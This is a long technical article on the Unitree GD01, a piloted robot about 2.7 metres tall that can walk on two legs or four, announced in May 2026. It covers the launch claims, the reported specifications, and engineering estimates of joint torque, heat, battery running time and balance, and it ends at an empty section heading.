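# The Unitree GD01, a piloted walking robot

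## What Unitree announced on 12 May 2026

The Unitree GD01 is a walking robot about 2.7 metres tall with a seat for one person in its chest. It walks upright on two legs, or leans back and walks on its arms and legs. Unitree Robotics, a company in Hangzhou, China, best known for robot dogs and much smaller human-shaped robots, presented it on Tuesday 12 May 2026 with a starting price of 3.9 million yuan. The company calls it a mecha, a word from Japanese science fiction for a large walking machine, usually human-shaped, that a person drives from inside. Caixin's *Unitree Unveils ‘World’s First’ Production-Ready Mecha* (2026) defines the word more broadly, as a manned or sentient machine, which would include robots with no driver. The GD01 is both a mecha and a humanoid, which is any robot with a torso, two arms and two legs, whatever its size and whether or not anyone rides in it.

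Unitree launched the GD01 with a short film and a few lines of text. The company posted the one-minute video on the Chinese social network Weibo and disclosed nothing further, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree unveils world's first mass-produced manned mecha GD01*. It also put the film on YouTube and X. In the film, Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder and chief executive, climbs into the machine. There is no ladder, so anyone boarding has to scramble awkwardly up the leg, according to Live Science's *China's real-life 'transformer' mech is a giant humanoid robot*. Heise online's *Unitree shows the more than 3 m tall mecha-like humanoid robot GD01* describes the cabin as an open cage of metal tubes around a sports seat with belts.

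In the footage, the machine walks forward on two legs and knocks over a wall of concrete blocks laid without mortar. It also leans backward and sets off on all fours. Zhang, in *Unitree unveils world's first mass-produced manned mecha*, describes the robot lowering its body, folding its legs and shifting its centre of gravity within seconds to make this change. According to Cheng (2026), in *Unitree Robotics debuts world's first mass-produced robot GD01*, Unitree presented the footage as running at real speed. Companies often speed up films of slow robots. According to most launch reports, Wang drove throughout, though some viewers saw a helmeted dummy in the seat during the walk.

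### The company's wording

Unitree's short English post on X, which ForkLog reproduces in full, calls the GD01 "the world's first production-ready manned mecha" and "a civilian vehicle". It says the robot can transform and weighs about 500 kg "with you inside", and asks everyone to use it "in a Friendly and Safe manner". A notice from Unitree (2026) on the Zhejiang provincial government's English site keeps "production-ready" and "civilian vehicle" but omits "world's first". Unitree also asked users to refrain from "dangerous modifications" and hazardous use, according to Christian's *Unitree Shows Off Fully Functional Mecha Suit*.

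The English announcement says "production-ready", while the Chinese word is 量产, or volume production. *从机甲量产到AI适配 人形机器人商业化提速* (吴 and 张, 2026), a report for the Economic Information Daily, uses 量产 to describe the launch, and several English-language outlets accordingly wrote "mass-produced". A production-ready design is final and a factory could start on it, whereas mass production means that a factory is already making copies.

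Unitree itself qualified both versions within a day. Huang Jiawei, of the company's marketing department, told the Global Times on launch day that the price was a preliminary reference figure and that the production version might still change. Newsgd's *Science fiction becomes reality* includes Huang's remarks, along with the caution that cutting the cost and improving the machine's functions would take time. On 13 May Wang told the state news agency Xinhua that the mecha was still being developed and improved (朱, 2026, *中国企业发布载人变形机甲吸引广泛关注*). Eleven weeks later, China Daily's *Unitree Robotics founder featured in TIME magazine* (2026) called it a prototype.

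The machine in the film also looks like a prototype. Parts of its metal frame are padded with pieces of bicycle tyre, which Notebookcheck's *What Unitree’s 11-foot manned mecha robot can do* took as a sign that sales were not close. Unitree still expects to alter the design, so "production-ready" is best read as a statement of intent.

The term "civilian vehicle" places the GD01 outside the military, which matters because the machine looks armoured and breaks walls. It also classes the GD01 as transport, for which a buyer would expect licences, insurance and road rules.

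### Stated specifications

The launch post includes the robot's weight and price but very little else that an engineer could use. Other details came from reporters, including Charlie Campbell of TIME, who saw the machine when Wang showed it to him for a cover story. In *The Robots Cometh*, Campbell (2026) describes titanium-alloy limbs and a carbon-fibre casing.

| Item | What is stated | Source |
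|---|---|---|
| Weight | About 500 kg with the pilot aboard | Unitree's post, in ForkLog |
| Seats | One | 朱, from the film |
| Postures | Two-legged mode and four-legged mode | Cheng; 朱 |
| Cabin | Semi-open, with joystick control | 吴 and 张 |
| Frame | Titanium alloy and aerospace-grade aluminium | Live Science |
| Shell | Carbon fibre | Live Science; Campbell |
| Motors | Electric, of Unitree's own design | 吴 and 张 |
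| Starting price | 3.9 million yuan, or $650,000 in the English announcement | Cheng |

The weight includes the pilot, so with a 75 kg pilot the machine itself would weigh about 425 kg. Some later accounts, including Campbell's, give half a ton as the weight of the robot alone. The two prices do not match at that day's exchange rate, which made 3.9 million yuan worth about $574,000.

According to Cheng, Unitree intends the two-legged mode for walking and turning on city streets, and the four-legged mode for stairs, slopes and other difficult terrain. The film shows the machine walking only on flat surfaces, according to heise online.

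The launch post gives no height. Published figures range from 2.7 to 3.4 metres, and 2.7 is the most common. Newsgd gives roughly 2.7 m, and Hu (2026), in *China’s Unitree Debuts World's First Pilotable ‘Mech’ Humanoid for USD574,200* for the business news service Yicai, writes "as tall as 2.7 meters". Campbell gives 9 feet, or 2.74 m. In the following months, TechNode's *Beyond mobility* (2026) and *王兴兴回应造390万载人机甲* (2026), a Chinese technology news report from 快科技, both gave "nearly 2.7". Farrant (2026), in *China’s Unitree unveils a rideable, wall-smashing robot straight out of science fiction* for the broadcaster Euronews, gives a slightly higher figure of roughly 2.8 m.

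A second group of sources gives a height of about 3 metres. Live Science attributes "nearly 10 feet" to Unitree's representatives, Fast Company's *Unitree just brought the Transformer robot into real life* gives 9.8 feet (2.99 m), and the South African technology site Stuff has "almost three-metre-tall". 东方财富网's *售价390万元起 宇树科技变形机甲亮相* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, also gave about 3 m when Unitree exhibited the machine at a trade fair in Hangzhou in September. The tallest figures are heise online's 3.4 m and Notebookcheck's 11 feet (3.35 m), and both outlets seem to have had only the launch film to judge from.

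The 2.7 m figure has the best support, since TIME's team photographed the machine in Hangzhou in June and the Chinese press was still using the number in September. Posture may explain part of the difference between the reported heights. A legged robot usually stands with its knees bent and gains height when it straightens them, and none of these reports specifies the stance. Straightening the legs could plausibly raise the height from 2.7 m towards 3 m, but probably not to 3.4 m.

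Unitree left out more specifications than it gave. Farrant lists battery life, maximum speed, payload and operating time among the omissions. According to 朱, people in the industry told Xinhua that they were also waiting for details of joint cooling and energy use. The launch post does not give the range, battery capacity, number of joints or joint torque, and heise online could not find the GD01 on Unitree's website. By contrast, Unitree gave a trotting speed, a joint count and a maximum joint torque for its G1 humanoid, as reported in Dezeen's *Unitree G1 Robot*. An outsider can estimate the loads on the GD01's legs from its weight and approximate height, but cannot use those figures to work out how fast it can walk or how long it can walk before its battery runs out.

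### Unitree before the GD01

Wang was born in 1990 in Ningbo, on China's east coast. He told Campbell that he had been preoccupied with walking robots since he was ten, when he saw experiments by Marc Raibert, the founder of the American robot maker Boston Dynamics, on television. In his first year at university he built a small two-legged robot with about 200 yuan of parts. For his master's degree at Shanghai University he spent around 20,000 yuan on a four-legged robot called XDog. Videos of it spread online and attracted buyers and investors. He joined the drone maker DJI in 2016, left after two months, and founded Unitree that August, aged 26. For its first three years the firm sometimes struggled to pay its staff.

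Unitree's robot dogs stood out for their low prices. The Go1 of 2021 started at $2,700, and even the best-equipped version cost $8,500, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Unitree's Go1 Robot Dog Looks Pretty Great*. Unitree now has between 60 and 70 per cent of the world market for four-legged robots, according to figures reported by 朱. It moved on to humanoids with the H1, followed by the G1 in May 2024. The G1 is about 132 cm tall, weighs about 35 kg and went on sale at around $16,000. Most of the humanoids' buyers have been laboratories and universities. Unitree told the Shanghai Stock Exchange that research and education accounted for about 74 per cent of its humanoid-related revenue in the first three quarters of 2025.

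Unitree is usually reported to have shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025. 吴 and 张 add that it built more than 6,500 and ranked first, with 32.4 per cent of the world market. Zhang reports that the research firm Omdia counted about 4,200 out of roughly 13,000 worldwide and ranked Unitree second. Omdia's figures give a share of 32.3 per cent, so 吴 and 张 may have paired a market share from one count with a shipment total from another. On either count, Unitree can manufacture robots in the thousands, which makes its talk of production more credible than it would be from a start-up with a single prototype.

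Unitree announced the GD01 while preparing to sell shares to the public. CnTechPost reported that the company's revenue had more than quadrupled in 2025, to 1.708 billion yuan, and that in May it was planning to raise up to 4.2 billion yuan on Shanghai's STAR Market. When subscriptions opened in August, Unitree offered about 40.45 million shares at 150.80 yuan each. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) put the expected proceeds at about 6.10 billion yuan, from selling a tenth of the company.

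### Where the idea came from

Wang describes the robot's origin in Campbell's article, which TIME published on 23 July 2026. He went straight to his laboratory from a UFC (mixed martial arts) fight. He first thought of "a bigger robot for boxing competitions", then of an even bigger one with a person inside. He said Unitree also drew on the walking machines in James Cameron's film *Avatar*, which carry soldiers and copy their arm movements.

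Zhao Nan, an early investor in Unitree, gave Yicai a more commercial reason the day after the launch, describing the mecha as a highly visible way for the company to show off its sensors, controllers and engineering. Wang told Xinhua that the main purpose was to bring robots into more industries and give people better tools for work. At the Hangzhou trade fair in September, he called the GD01 the off-road vehicle among robots, meant for rough outdoor ground and not for use indoors in cities, 快科技 reported.

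These accounts can all be true, since a founder can have an idea at a fight, see its publicity value and look for a use afterwards. But the uses came late, and the description of them was still changing four months after the company announced a price.

### Joints, balance and control

A degree of freedom is one independent way a mechanism can move. A door on its hinges has one, and a human shoulder has three. In most legged robots each powered joint turns about a single axis, so the number of powered joints equals the number of powered degrees of freedom. The G1 has between 23 and 43, depending on the version.

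Besides its joints, a walking robot has six degrees of freedom that no motor drives: its body can shift forward, sideways or up, and it can pitch, roll or turn. The robot can change these only by pushing against the ground with its feet, which is much of why walking is difficult. A two-legged robot that loses power in mid-stride falls over, whereas a car that loses power rolls to a stop, still upright.

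Engineers call the car's situation static balance. A vertical line through the centre of mass meets the ground inside the area enclosed by the wheels or feet, so the machine stays upright without moving. A robot with four limbs on the ground can do this quite easily. On two feet the area is small, and an ordinary stride carries the centre of mass beyond it, so the body is already tipping when the next foot lands. In dynamic balance, a machine stays upright by continually correcting its position and stepping, and would fall if it stopped moving.

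In a learned controller, a neural network works out those corrections many times a second. It takes in sensor readings such as joint angles and body tilt, and outputs a command for every joint. Engineers usually train the network in simulation by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. A simulated copy of the robot tries to walk, a scoring rule rewards staying upright and penalises falls, and the training program adjusts the network towards higher scores over a very large number of attempts. The engineers then load the network onto the real machine. Unitree's G1 relies on deep reinforcement learning and simulation training, according to Dezeen. The GD01's launch post has nothing about its controller.

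Each command goes to an actuator, which is the motor, gearbox and electronics that drive one joint. An electric motor alone spins fast but with little turning force, or torque, so the gearbox reduces the speed to increase the torque. Torque is the force multiplied by its distance from the joint, measured at right angles to the force, and its unit is the newton-metre (N·m). A 10 kg weight at the end of a horizontal arm half a metre long puts 10 × 9.8 × 0.5 = 49 N·m on the shoulder, not counting the weight of the arm.

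Each motor in the Go1 robot dog can produce up to 23.7 N·m of torque, and the strongest joint in the G1 can produce 120 N·m. The torque a joint needs rises with both the robot's weight and the length of its limbs. The GD01 with its pilot weighs about 14 times as much as a G1 and stands about twice as tall. If the two had the same proportions and held the same crouch, the GD01's knees would need nearly 30 times as much torque as the G1's.

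## Frame, motors and battery: how an electric robot carries half a tonne

Unitree's share prospectus (May 2026) lists the GD01 at about 420 kg, which leaves about 80 kg of the stated half-tonne for the pilot. It also gives a walking speed of about 5 km/h, a figure missing from the launch post.

Eighty kilograms is a modest load for a robot of that weight. In the same product tables, Unitree's four-legged B2 weighs about 60 kg and can keep walking with more than 40 kg on its back, and the 37 kg A2 can do so with more than 25 kg. Both carry about two-thirds of their own weight, whereas the GD01 carries about a fifth. The comparison is rough, because Unitree has not given a maximum load for the GD01 and the smaller robots spread theirs over four legs. Still, physics predicts that a larger machine will carry a smaller share of its own weight.

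Unitree lists the GD01 among its humanoids, for use in research and civilian transport. The company's 15 major development projects at the end of 2025 did not include a passenger-carrying robot. The closest was a "first-generation full-size large two-legged robot" meant for factories, public services and laboratories. The GD01 may have grown out of that project or out of two others, one on joint modules and one on lightweight structures. Alternatively, Unitree may have started it in the months before the launch, or thought it too minor to list.

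### How weight and torque grow with size

If every dimension of a robot is doubled and the materials stay the same, its volume and weight increase by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The legs are also twice as long, so in the same crouch the weight acts twice as far from the knee, and the knee needs 8 × 2 = 16 times the torque. In general, scaling a robot by a factor s multiplies its mass by s³ and the torque its joints need by s⁴.

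The G1 is 1.32 m tall, weighs 35 kg and has a peak knee torque of 120 N·m. Scaled up 2.05 times to a height of 2.7 m, it would weigh 8.6 times as much, about 300 kg, and would need 17.5 times the peak torque, about 2,100 N·m. The basic G1's weaker knee, at about 90 N·m, would scale to about 1,600 N·m. Small errors in height matter because the required torque rises with the fourth power of the scale factor. Some specifications put the G1 at 1.27 m, which would give about 340 kg and 2,450 N·m.

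Two of Unitree's adult-sized humanoids provide a check on these figures. Unitree lists the H2 Plus as 1.82 m tall and about 70 kg, with a peak leg torque of 360 N·m. The older H1 is about 1.80 m tall and weighs 47 kg. Its knee torque is also about 360 N·m, according to Humanoid Hub's *Unitree H1*, a third-party specification page and so a weaker source.

| Starting robot | Scale factor to 2.7 m | Mass after scaling | Peak torque after scaling | Peak torque if the mass is 500 kg |
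|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 2.05 | 300 kg | 2,100 N·m | 3,500 N·m |
| H1 | 1.50 | 160 kg | 1,800 N·m | 5,700 N·m |
| H2 Plus | 1.48 | 230 kg | 1,700 N·m | 3,800 N·m |

Simple scaling of the three robots gives similar torques, but the real GD01 is much heavier than any of the enlarged versions. Even without its pilot, it weighs 40 per cent more than the enlarged G1. A seat and a protective cage account for some of the difference. Thicker limbs and larger joints probably account for much of the rest, since enlarging every part of a small robot in proportion isn't enough to make a working large one.

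The last column shows the torque the GD01 would need to be as agile for its weight as each smaller robot. This is a demanding standard, since the G1 can do a sideways somersault from standing, which a vehicle does not need to do.

Motors also get harder to build at this scale. A motor's torque is the magnetic force on the surface of its rotor (the spinning part) multiplied by the rotor's radius. If the force on each square centimetre stays the same, doubling a motor's dimensions makes the surface four times as large and the radius twice as long, so the torque rises eightfold. The motor's weight also rises eightfold, but a leg twice the size needs sixteen times the torque. The designer has to give the motors a larger share of the robot's weight, gear them down further, or accept a less agile machine.

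### A check on one bent leg

Scaling up from a smaller robot gives the torque a larger one would need to keep the same abilities. The torque needed just to stand can be calculated more directly from the robot's weight and the horizontal distance between that weight and the knee.

Suppose the GD01's legs are half its height, with a thigh and shin of 0.65 m each, and the hip is directly above the ankle. If the knee bends by 40 degrees, the thigh and shin each lean 20 degrees from vertical, which puts the knee 0.65 × sin 20° = 0.22 m in front of the line between hip and ankle. When the whole 500 kg rests on that leg, the torque at the knee is 500 × 9.8 × 0.22, or about 1,090 N·m. The torque is about 550 N·m at a 20-degree bend and about 1,590 N·m at a 60-degree bend. These values are slightly high because the knee does not have to hold up the shin and foot.

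When the robot walks, its foot at times pushes on the ground with more than the robot's weight, because the leg has to slow the body's fall or lift it. If that force reaches one and a half times the weight, the knee needs about 1,600 N·m of torque at a 40-degree bend and 2,400 N·m at 60 degrees. Simple scaling gave 1,700 to 2,100 N·m. Unitree has published no figure for the GD01's peak knee torque, but around 2,000 N·m is a reasonable estimate.

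A 2,000 N·m knee would have far less torque in reserve than the G1's. In the same 40-degree crouch on one leg, the G1 needs about 37 N·m, less than a third of its peak, while the GD01 would need more than half of its own. The GD01 could still walk at 5 km/h but would have little torque left for jumping or recovering from a bad stumble. Straighter legs would help, since the torque needed falls quickly as the knee moves back under the hip.

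### Inside an electric joint

In the kind of joint Unitree builds, the robot's controller sends commands to the drive electronics. Fast switches there turn the battery's direct current into three alternating currents, timed to the rotor's position. These currents flow through copper coils and create a magnetic field that turns the rotor by pulling on its permanent magnets. Torque is roughly proportional to current, so the electronics can set the torque by adjusting the current.

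The motor drives a planetary gearbox, in which a small central gear turns several gears around it. These roll inside a toothed ring and drive the output. Bearings carry the weight of the limb. Sensors called encoders measure the angle many times a second and send it to the drive electronics and the controller, which use it to correct the next command.

*Unitree GO-M8010-6*, an entry in the third-party parts database ServoDatabase, lists specifications for a small Unitree joint motor. The motor weighs about 530 g and produces 23.7 N·m, the same torque as the motors in the Go1 robot dog. Its gear ratio is 6.33 to 1, so the motor itself supplies only about 3.7 N·m, ignoring friction. The encoder distinguishes 32,768 positions per turn, each about a hundredth of a degree. The controller can command an angle, a speed or a torque, and can also make the joint behave like a spring of chosen stiffness.

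A gear ratio of 6.33 is unusually low for a robot joint. In industrial arms, small motors commonly drive gearboxes with ratios of 30, 100 or 200 to 1. Unitree pairs a stronger motor with a gearbox ratio below about 20 to 1, an arrangement engineers call quasi-direct drive. Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki (2026), in *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics*, trace its popularity to the Mini Cheetah, a robot MIT built in 2018. They put the efficiency of these gearboxes at 95 to 98 per cent. The usual high-ratio alternative, the strain-wave gearbox, works by flexing a thin toothed ring and reaches 85 to 90 per cent.

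A low gear ratio also helps a leg withstand the impact of each step. When a foot hits the ground, the shock travels back through the gears to the motor. The gears effectively multiply the rotor's inertia by the square of the gear ratio, which is 100 times at 10 to 1 and 10,000 times at 100 to 1. At the lower ratio, the joint turns under the impact and the leg absorbs the shock, while at the higher ratio the gear teeth take most of it.

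This compromise is harder in a heavy robot. To deliver 2,000 N·m at the knee through a 10 to 1 gearbox, a motor would have to produce 200 N·m, about as much as a family car's petrol engine. At 100 to 1 it would need only 20 N·m, but the joint would be stiff and slow. A large leg can swing more slowly than a small one, so Unitree could reasonably have chosen a higher ratio for the GD01 than for its robot dogs. The company has not published the ratio.

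In its prospectus, Unitree describes a gearbox meant to survive repeated shocks. Its gears can shift slightly to share the load, and an elastic ring cushions the impact. Of the 12 core technologies in the prospectus, it is the only one in trial production, while ten others are in volume production. A half-tonne walking robot would be an obvious use for the gearbox, though Unitree does not connect the two.

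The weight of the joints limits the design. Humanoid Hub gives the H1's joints a torque density of 189 N·m per kilogram, compared with about 45 for the small motor in ServoDatabase. Humanoid Hub also lists peak torques of about 220 N·m at the H1's hip and 59 N·m at its ankle. Each of the H1's legs has three hip joints, one knee and one ankle, with a combined torque about three times that of the knee alone. If the GD01 divides torque among its joints in the same way and its knees produce 2,000 N·m each, its two legs need about 12,000 N·m in total. Joints with the H1's torque density would weigh about 63 kg, while joints with the small motor's would weigh about 270 kg, nearly two-thirds of the machine's weight. Neither figure includes the frame, the battery or the arms, and the arms also have to carry weight in four-legged mode. The GD01 is therefore feasible with joints close to the best torque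 density quoted for Unitree's humanoids, but barely feasible with scaled-up versions of the company's early robot-dog motors.

### Heat

A motor's torque is proportional to the current in its coils, but the heating is proportional to the square of the current. When the GD01 shifts its weight from two bent legs to one, the torque in the supporting knee doubles, so the heating in that knee's coils quadruples. Holding a crouch also heats the motor, because it takes a steady current even though it does no mechanical work.

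Overheating was the main weakness of Unitree's first humanoids. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the early G1 could hold 2 kg at arm's length for only a few seconds before it had to cool down. With bent arms, it could hold 2 to 3 kg for two or three minutes. It then needed about half an hour before it could work again, and probably an hour before it could resume a real task. Newer G1s can carry 5 kg with bent arms for 10 to 15 minutes and need 5 to 10 minutes to cool. Knuhtsen and colleagues had no endurance-test data, so they estimated these figures from the robots' hardware and operators' accounts.

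They attribute the improvement mainly to motors that need less current. Reshaped magnets pull more smoothly as the rotor turns, and tighter coils fit more copper into the same space, which lowers electrical resistance. Cooling played a smaller part. The G1 has fans only at the main control board and the hips. A sealed chamber at the knee spreads heat by letting a liquid evaporate at the hot spot and condense elsewhere. In October 2025 Unitree added active cooling around the pelvis.

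The prospectus describes more cooling methods, including air channels inside the joints, one fan that cools several parts, and a miniature water-cooling system. In it, Unitree says its joints can work for long periods at temperatures from −20 to 55 °C and are sealed to IP67, a standard for keeping out dust and surviving brief immersion. Sealing makes cooling harder, because air can't flow over the coils and their heat has to pass through the casing. Unitree has not said which of these methods it uses in the GD01.

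### Electric drive and hydraulics

Earlier builders of large walking machines often used hydraulics, in which a pump pushes oil into cylinders and the oil pushes pistons that move the limbs. Hydraulics are attractive because a small cylinder can produce a large force. At 200 bar, a common pressure in construction machinery, a piston 5 cm across, in a cylinder that a person could hold in one hand, pushes with about 39,000 N, the weight of four tonnes. Acting 10 cm from a knee, that force would produce a torque of about 3,900 N·m, nearly twice the estimate for the GD01's knee.

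Hydraulic legs can also hold a robot still without using energy, because closing a valve traps the oil. The pump and its engine or motor can sit in the body, which keeps the limbs lighter, and the oil carries heat to a central cooler.

The drawbacks of hydraulics come from the equipment around the cylinder, which includes a pump, a tank, hoses and a precise valve for every joint. Valves control motion by restricting the flow of oil, which wastes energy as heat. Hoses leak and pumps are noisy. Boston Dynamics used bulky hydraulic joints in its early robots, and Knuhtsen and colleagues describe such designs as expensive, hard to manufacture and often difficult to maintain. Unitree makes a similar case for electric drive in its prospectus, citing precise control, fast response, low noise, easy maintenance and much cheaper hardware.

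Electric drive also lets Unitree use methods on the GD01 that it already applies to thousands of smaller robots. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the company can produce a sample of a redesigned joint within weeks, while a Western humanoid company may need more than three months. But the GD01 needs heavy motors in or near its joints to produce torque, and unlike a hydraulic machine, it uses energy to stand still. A brake in each joint could let it stand without using energy but would add weight, and Unitree has not mentioned any brakes.

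According to 吴 and 张, Unitree says that it developed the motors for the GD01's drive system in-house, that they cost over 80 per cent less than a traditional hydraulic system, and that over 90 per cent of the parts come from local suppliers.

The claim about the motors has the best support, since Knuhtsen and colleagues also report that Unitree develops its own motors and gearboxes. According to the prospectus, Unitree designs and assembles its joints, but it buys most machined parts made to order and contracts out some work, including winding the motor coils.

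The cost claim is hard to assess because Unitree gave no baseline. The saving could be on one joint, all the joints or the whole drive system, and the comparison could be with an existing hydraulic robot or a hypothetical one. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that Unitree's type of joint can be up to 80 per cent cheaper than one with strain-wave gearing, but that is not a comparison with hydraulics, so the similar figure does not confirm Unitree's. A large saving over hydraulics is plausible, but no evidence yet supports the exact figure.

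The local-parts figure can be consistent with the prospectus, in which imported materials make up about 20 per cent of Unitree's spending on materials between 2023 and 2025. The prospectus figure covers spending across the whole company, while the GD01 figure may count parts. A robot with hundreds of Chinese brackets and screws and a few expensive foreign chips could easily be over 90 per cent local by number of parts but much less by value.

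### Frame and shell

Enlarging a robot also increases the stress in its limbs. The load that bends a leg grows as s⁴, like the torque at the knee, while the ability of the leg's cross-section to resist bending grows only as s³. A G1 enlarged to 2.7 m would therefore have about twice the limb stress of the original, and at the GD01's actual weight it would have about 3.4 times as much. The builder has to use stronger materials, make the limbs thicker than simple scaling would, or both.

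According to 吴 and 张, Unitree describes the GD01's material only as "high-strength alloy". Live Science and Campbell are more specific, listing titanium, aluminium and carbon fibre.

These materials suit different jobs. A common aerospace titanium alloy weighs a little over half as much as steel for the same volume and bears several times the load of ordinary structural steel before it bends permanently. Strong aluminium alloys are lighter still, much easier to machine, and close to titanium in strength per kilogram. But a titanium part can be smaller for the same strength, which helps in a crowded knee or ankle. Bars of steel, aluminium and titanium with the same length and weight stretch by about the same amount under the same pull, so a designer who wants a stiffer limb without adding weight has to make it wider and hollow.

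Carbon fibre in resin can be stiffer for its weight than all three metals, but mainly along the direction of the fibres. It cracks under sharp blows that would only dent metal, so it makes a good light cover but is a less obvious choice for a part that hits concrete blocks. Unitree writes in its prospectus that it often saves space by using composites for an outer shell that also serves as the robot's skeleton. The GD01's visible metal frame suggests a more conventional structure, with the metal taking most of the load.

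Saving weight low on the leg helps more than saving it in the body. The hip has to swing the foot forward at every step, and the effort this takes depends on the foot's mass multiplied by the square of its distance from the hip. A kilogram at the foot is therefore four times as hard to swing as a kilogram halfway up the leg, near the knee. Lighter feet and shins allow smaller hip motors, which reduce the load on the knees.

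### Power, battery and running time

The GD01's weight and speed allow a rough estimate of its power use and running time. Engineers compare walking machines by their cost of transport, a number without units that equals the energy used divided by the weight moved and the distance covered. Multiplying this number by the machine's weight and speed gives the power it draws.

The H1 provides a starting point, though not a laboratory measurement. According to Humanoid Hub, its 864 watt-hour battery lasts about 1.5 to 2 hours, so the robot draws 430 to 580 watts on average. The page does not give its speed, but if it walked at 1 to 1.5 metres per second, its cost of transport is between 0.6 and 1.2. If it stood for part of the time, the figure for walking is higher.

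If the GD01 does about as well, its power draw would be its weight times its speed times the cost of transport. At 500 kg and 5 km/h (1.39 metres per second), weight times speed is 500 × 9.8 × 1.39 = 6,800 watts, so the robot would draw between 4.1 and 8.2 kilowatts, or 0.8 to 1.6 kilowatt-hours per kilometre. An electric car three or four times as heavy typically uses 0.15 to 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilometre.

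The running time then depends on the battery's weight. The table assumes the battery stores 175 watt-hours per kilogram, which is typical of a complete lithium-ion pack.

| Battery weight | Energy | Running time at 4.1 kW | Running time at 8.2 kW | Distance at 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 3.5 kWh | 51 min | 26 min | 2 to 4 km |
| 40 kg | 7 kWh | 1 h 43 min | 51 min | 4 to 9 km |
| 60 kg | 10.5 kWh | 2 h 34 min | 1 h 17 min | 6 to 13 km |

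The middle row is the most likely, because a 40 kg battery would be about a tenth of the robot's weight, roughly the same share as in the H1. A fair guess is therefore about an hour of walking on flat ground, though the true figure could perhaps be half or double that. Hills, a deep crouch or frequent changes of posture would shorten the walking time, as would standing still while the pilot decides where to go, because the motors draw current even then.

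The battery also has to deliver power in bursts. A knee that produces 2,000 N·m while turning at 2 radians per second (a little over 100 degrees per second) delivers 4 kilowatts by itself. The H1's battery reaches at most 67 volts, and at that voltage even the upper average of 8.2 kilowatts would mean a current of over 120 amperes. A higher voltage would allow thinner cables and waste less energy, but would need careful insulation because the pilot sits close by. Unitree has already built a power-management system to absorb sudden high currents, for its robots' martial-arts show on Chinese television in February 2026, according to the prospectus.

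Heat may stop the GD01 before its battery runs out. When the robot walks on level ground at a steady speed, none of the energy it draws goes into gaining height or speed, so nearly all of it becomes heat. At four to eight kilowatts, that is as much heat as two to four domestic fan heaters produce, and much of it is released inside sealed joints. If the GD01 uses as much power per kilogram as the H1, it produces nearly 11 times as much heat, but at the same proportions its surface is only about 2.3 times as large, so each square centimetre would have to shed almost five times as much heat.

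朱 reports that people in the industry were waiting to learn how long the GD01 can work without a break, along with details of its cooling and energy use. Unitree's prospectus gives a running time for nearly every four-legged robot it lists, usually between two and five hours, but gives only weight and speed for the GD01. Unitree also warns investors there that the endurance and durability of general-purpose robots remain unproven at scale, and TechNode still counted battery life among the industry's unsolved problems in August.

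## Balance, walking and the change from two legs to four

Strong joints can support the GD01's weight, but on two legs it stays upright only if each foot lands in the right place. Engineers work out that place with a simplified model called the inverted pendulum, which treats the robot as one heavy point, its centre of mass, on top of a weightless leg that pivots at the foot. The point balances when it is directly above the foot, but if it drifts to one side, gravity tips it further that way, faster and faster.

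Because a real foot has length and width, the robot can press harder with its toes or heels to push its centre of mass back without moving its feet. This works only while the robot is tipping slowly and its centre of mass is above the support area, the patch of ground that its feet enclose. Otherwise it has to take a step.

### Where the foot has to land

The leg in the model pushes along its own length. If the centre of mass is at height h and a horizontal distance x from the foot, the horizontal part of the push is x/h times the vertical part. The vertical part has to equal the robot's weight to keep the body at the same height. The robot's mass cancels out, so the horizontal acceleration is g × x/h, where g is 9.8 m/s².

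Now suppose the robot is moving forward at speed v and puts a foot down a distance x ahead of its centre of mass. Until the body passes over that foot, the leg pushes it backward and slows it. Each kilogram of the robot has ½v² of kinetic energy, and the leg can take away ½(g/h)x² before the body reaches the foot. If the two amounts are equal, the robot comes to rest exactly above its foot. This gives

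x = v√(h/g)

and engineers call that spot the capture point.

The GD01's centre of mass is probably about 1.4 m above the ground, slightly over half its height, because the pilot sits in the chest. The square root of that height divided by gravitational acceleration is √(1.4/9.8) = 0.38 seconds. If the body is moving at 0.5 m/s, the foot has to land 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.19 m ahead of the centre of mass.

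If the foot lands short of the capture point, the body keeps moving past the foot and tips forward again. If the foot lands too far ahead, the body stops before it is over the foot and tips back. A walking robot steps slightly short of the capture point to keep moving, and steps on it only to stop.

At the GD01's listed speed of 5 km/h, the capture point is 0.53 m ahead. With 1.3 m legs and its hips kept at the height of a 40-degree crouch, the machine can step only about 0.44 m ahead, even with the front leg straight. To stop from full speed, it would probably need at least two steps, or one deep lunge that its knees might not be strong enough for.

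### Why a large robot falls slowly but is hard to correct

The pendulum's time constant is √(h/g). A balance error, meaning the distance between the capture point and the foot, grows by a factor of about 2.7 in each time constant if the robot does not correct it. The table compares the GD01 with the G1, Unitree's 1.32 m humanoid, assuming both have their centre of mass slightly above half height.

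| | G1 | GD01 |
|---|---|---|
| Height of centre of mass | 0.7 m | 1.4 m |
| Time constant | 0.27 s | 0.38 s |
| Time for a balance error to double | 0.19 s | 0.26 s |
| Capture point at 0.5 m/s | 0.13 m ahead | 0.19 m ahead |

The GD01 therefore has about 40 per cent more time to react. Its weight also helps it withstand shoves. A push that sets a 35 kg G1 moving at 50 centimetres per second would move the loaded GD01 at less than 4 centimetres per second.

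But the GD01 needs more time to move its legs. A leg of the same design but twice the length has eight times the mass, at twice the distance from the hip, so it is 32 times as hard to swing. Motors twice the size supply only eight times the torque. The leg therefore takes twice as long to swing through the same angle, while the fall takes only 1.4 times as long. Larger motors or different gearing can recover some of the difference, but they add weight or reduce speed. heise online's *Record-breaking* describes the G1 jumping 1.4 m from a standing start, further than its own height, so the G1 has power to spare for quick steps.

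A heavier robot also needs more force from the ground to correct a balance error, although its mass does not affect how fast the error grows (Ly, Dang and colleagues, 2026, *TACT-ful*). To slow its body at the same rate as a G1, the GD01 has to push about 14 times as hard, so a badly placed foot matters more.

The GD01's ankles may not help much either. If the ratio of ankle torque to knee torque is the same as in the H1, Unitree's older adult-sized humanoid, each ankle can supply about 330 N·m. That would shift the centre of pressure under one foot by only about 7 cm, enough to stop a drift of less than 0.2 metres per second. The robot would have to take a step to stop a faster drift.

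### From sensors to joint commands

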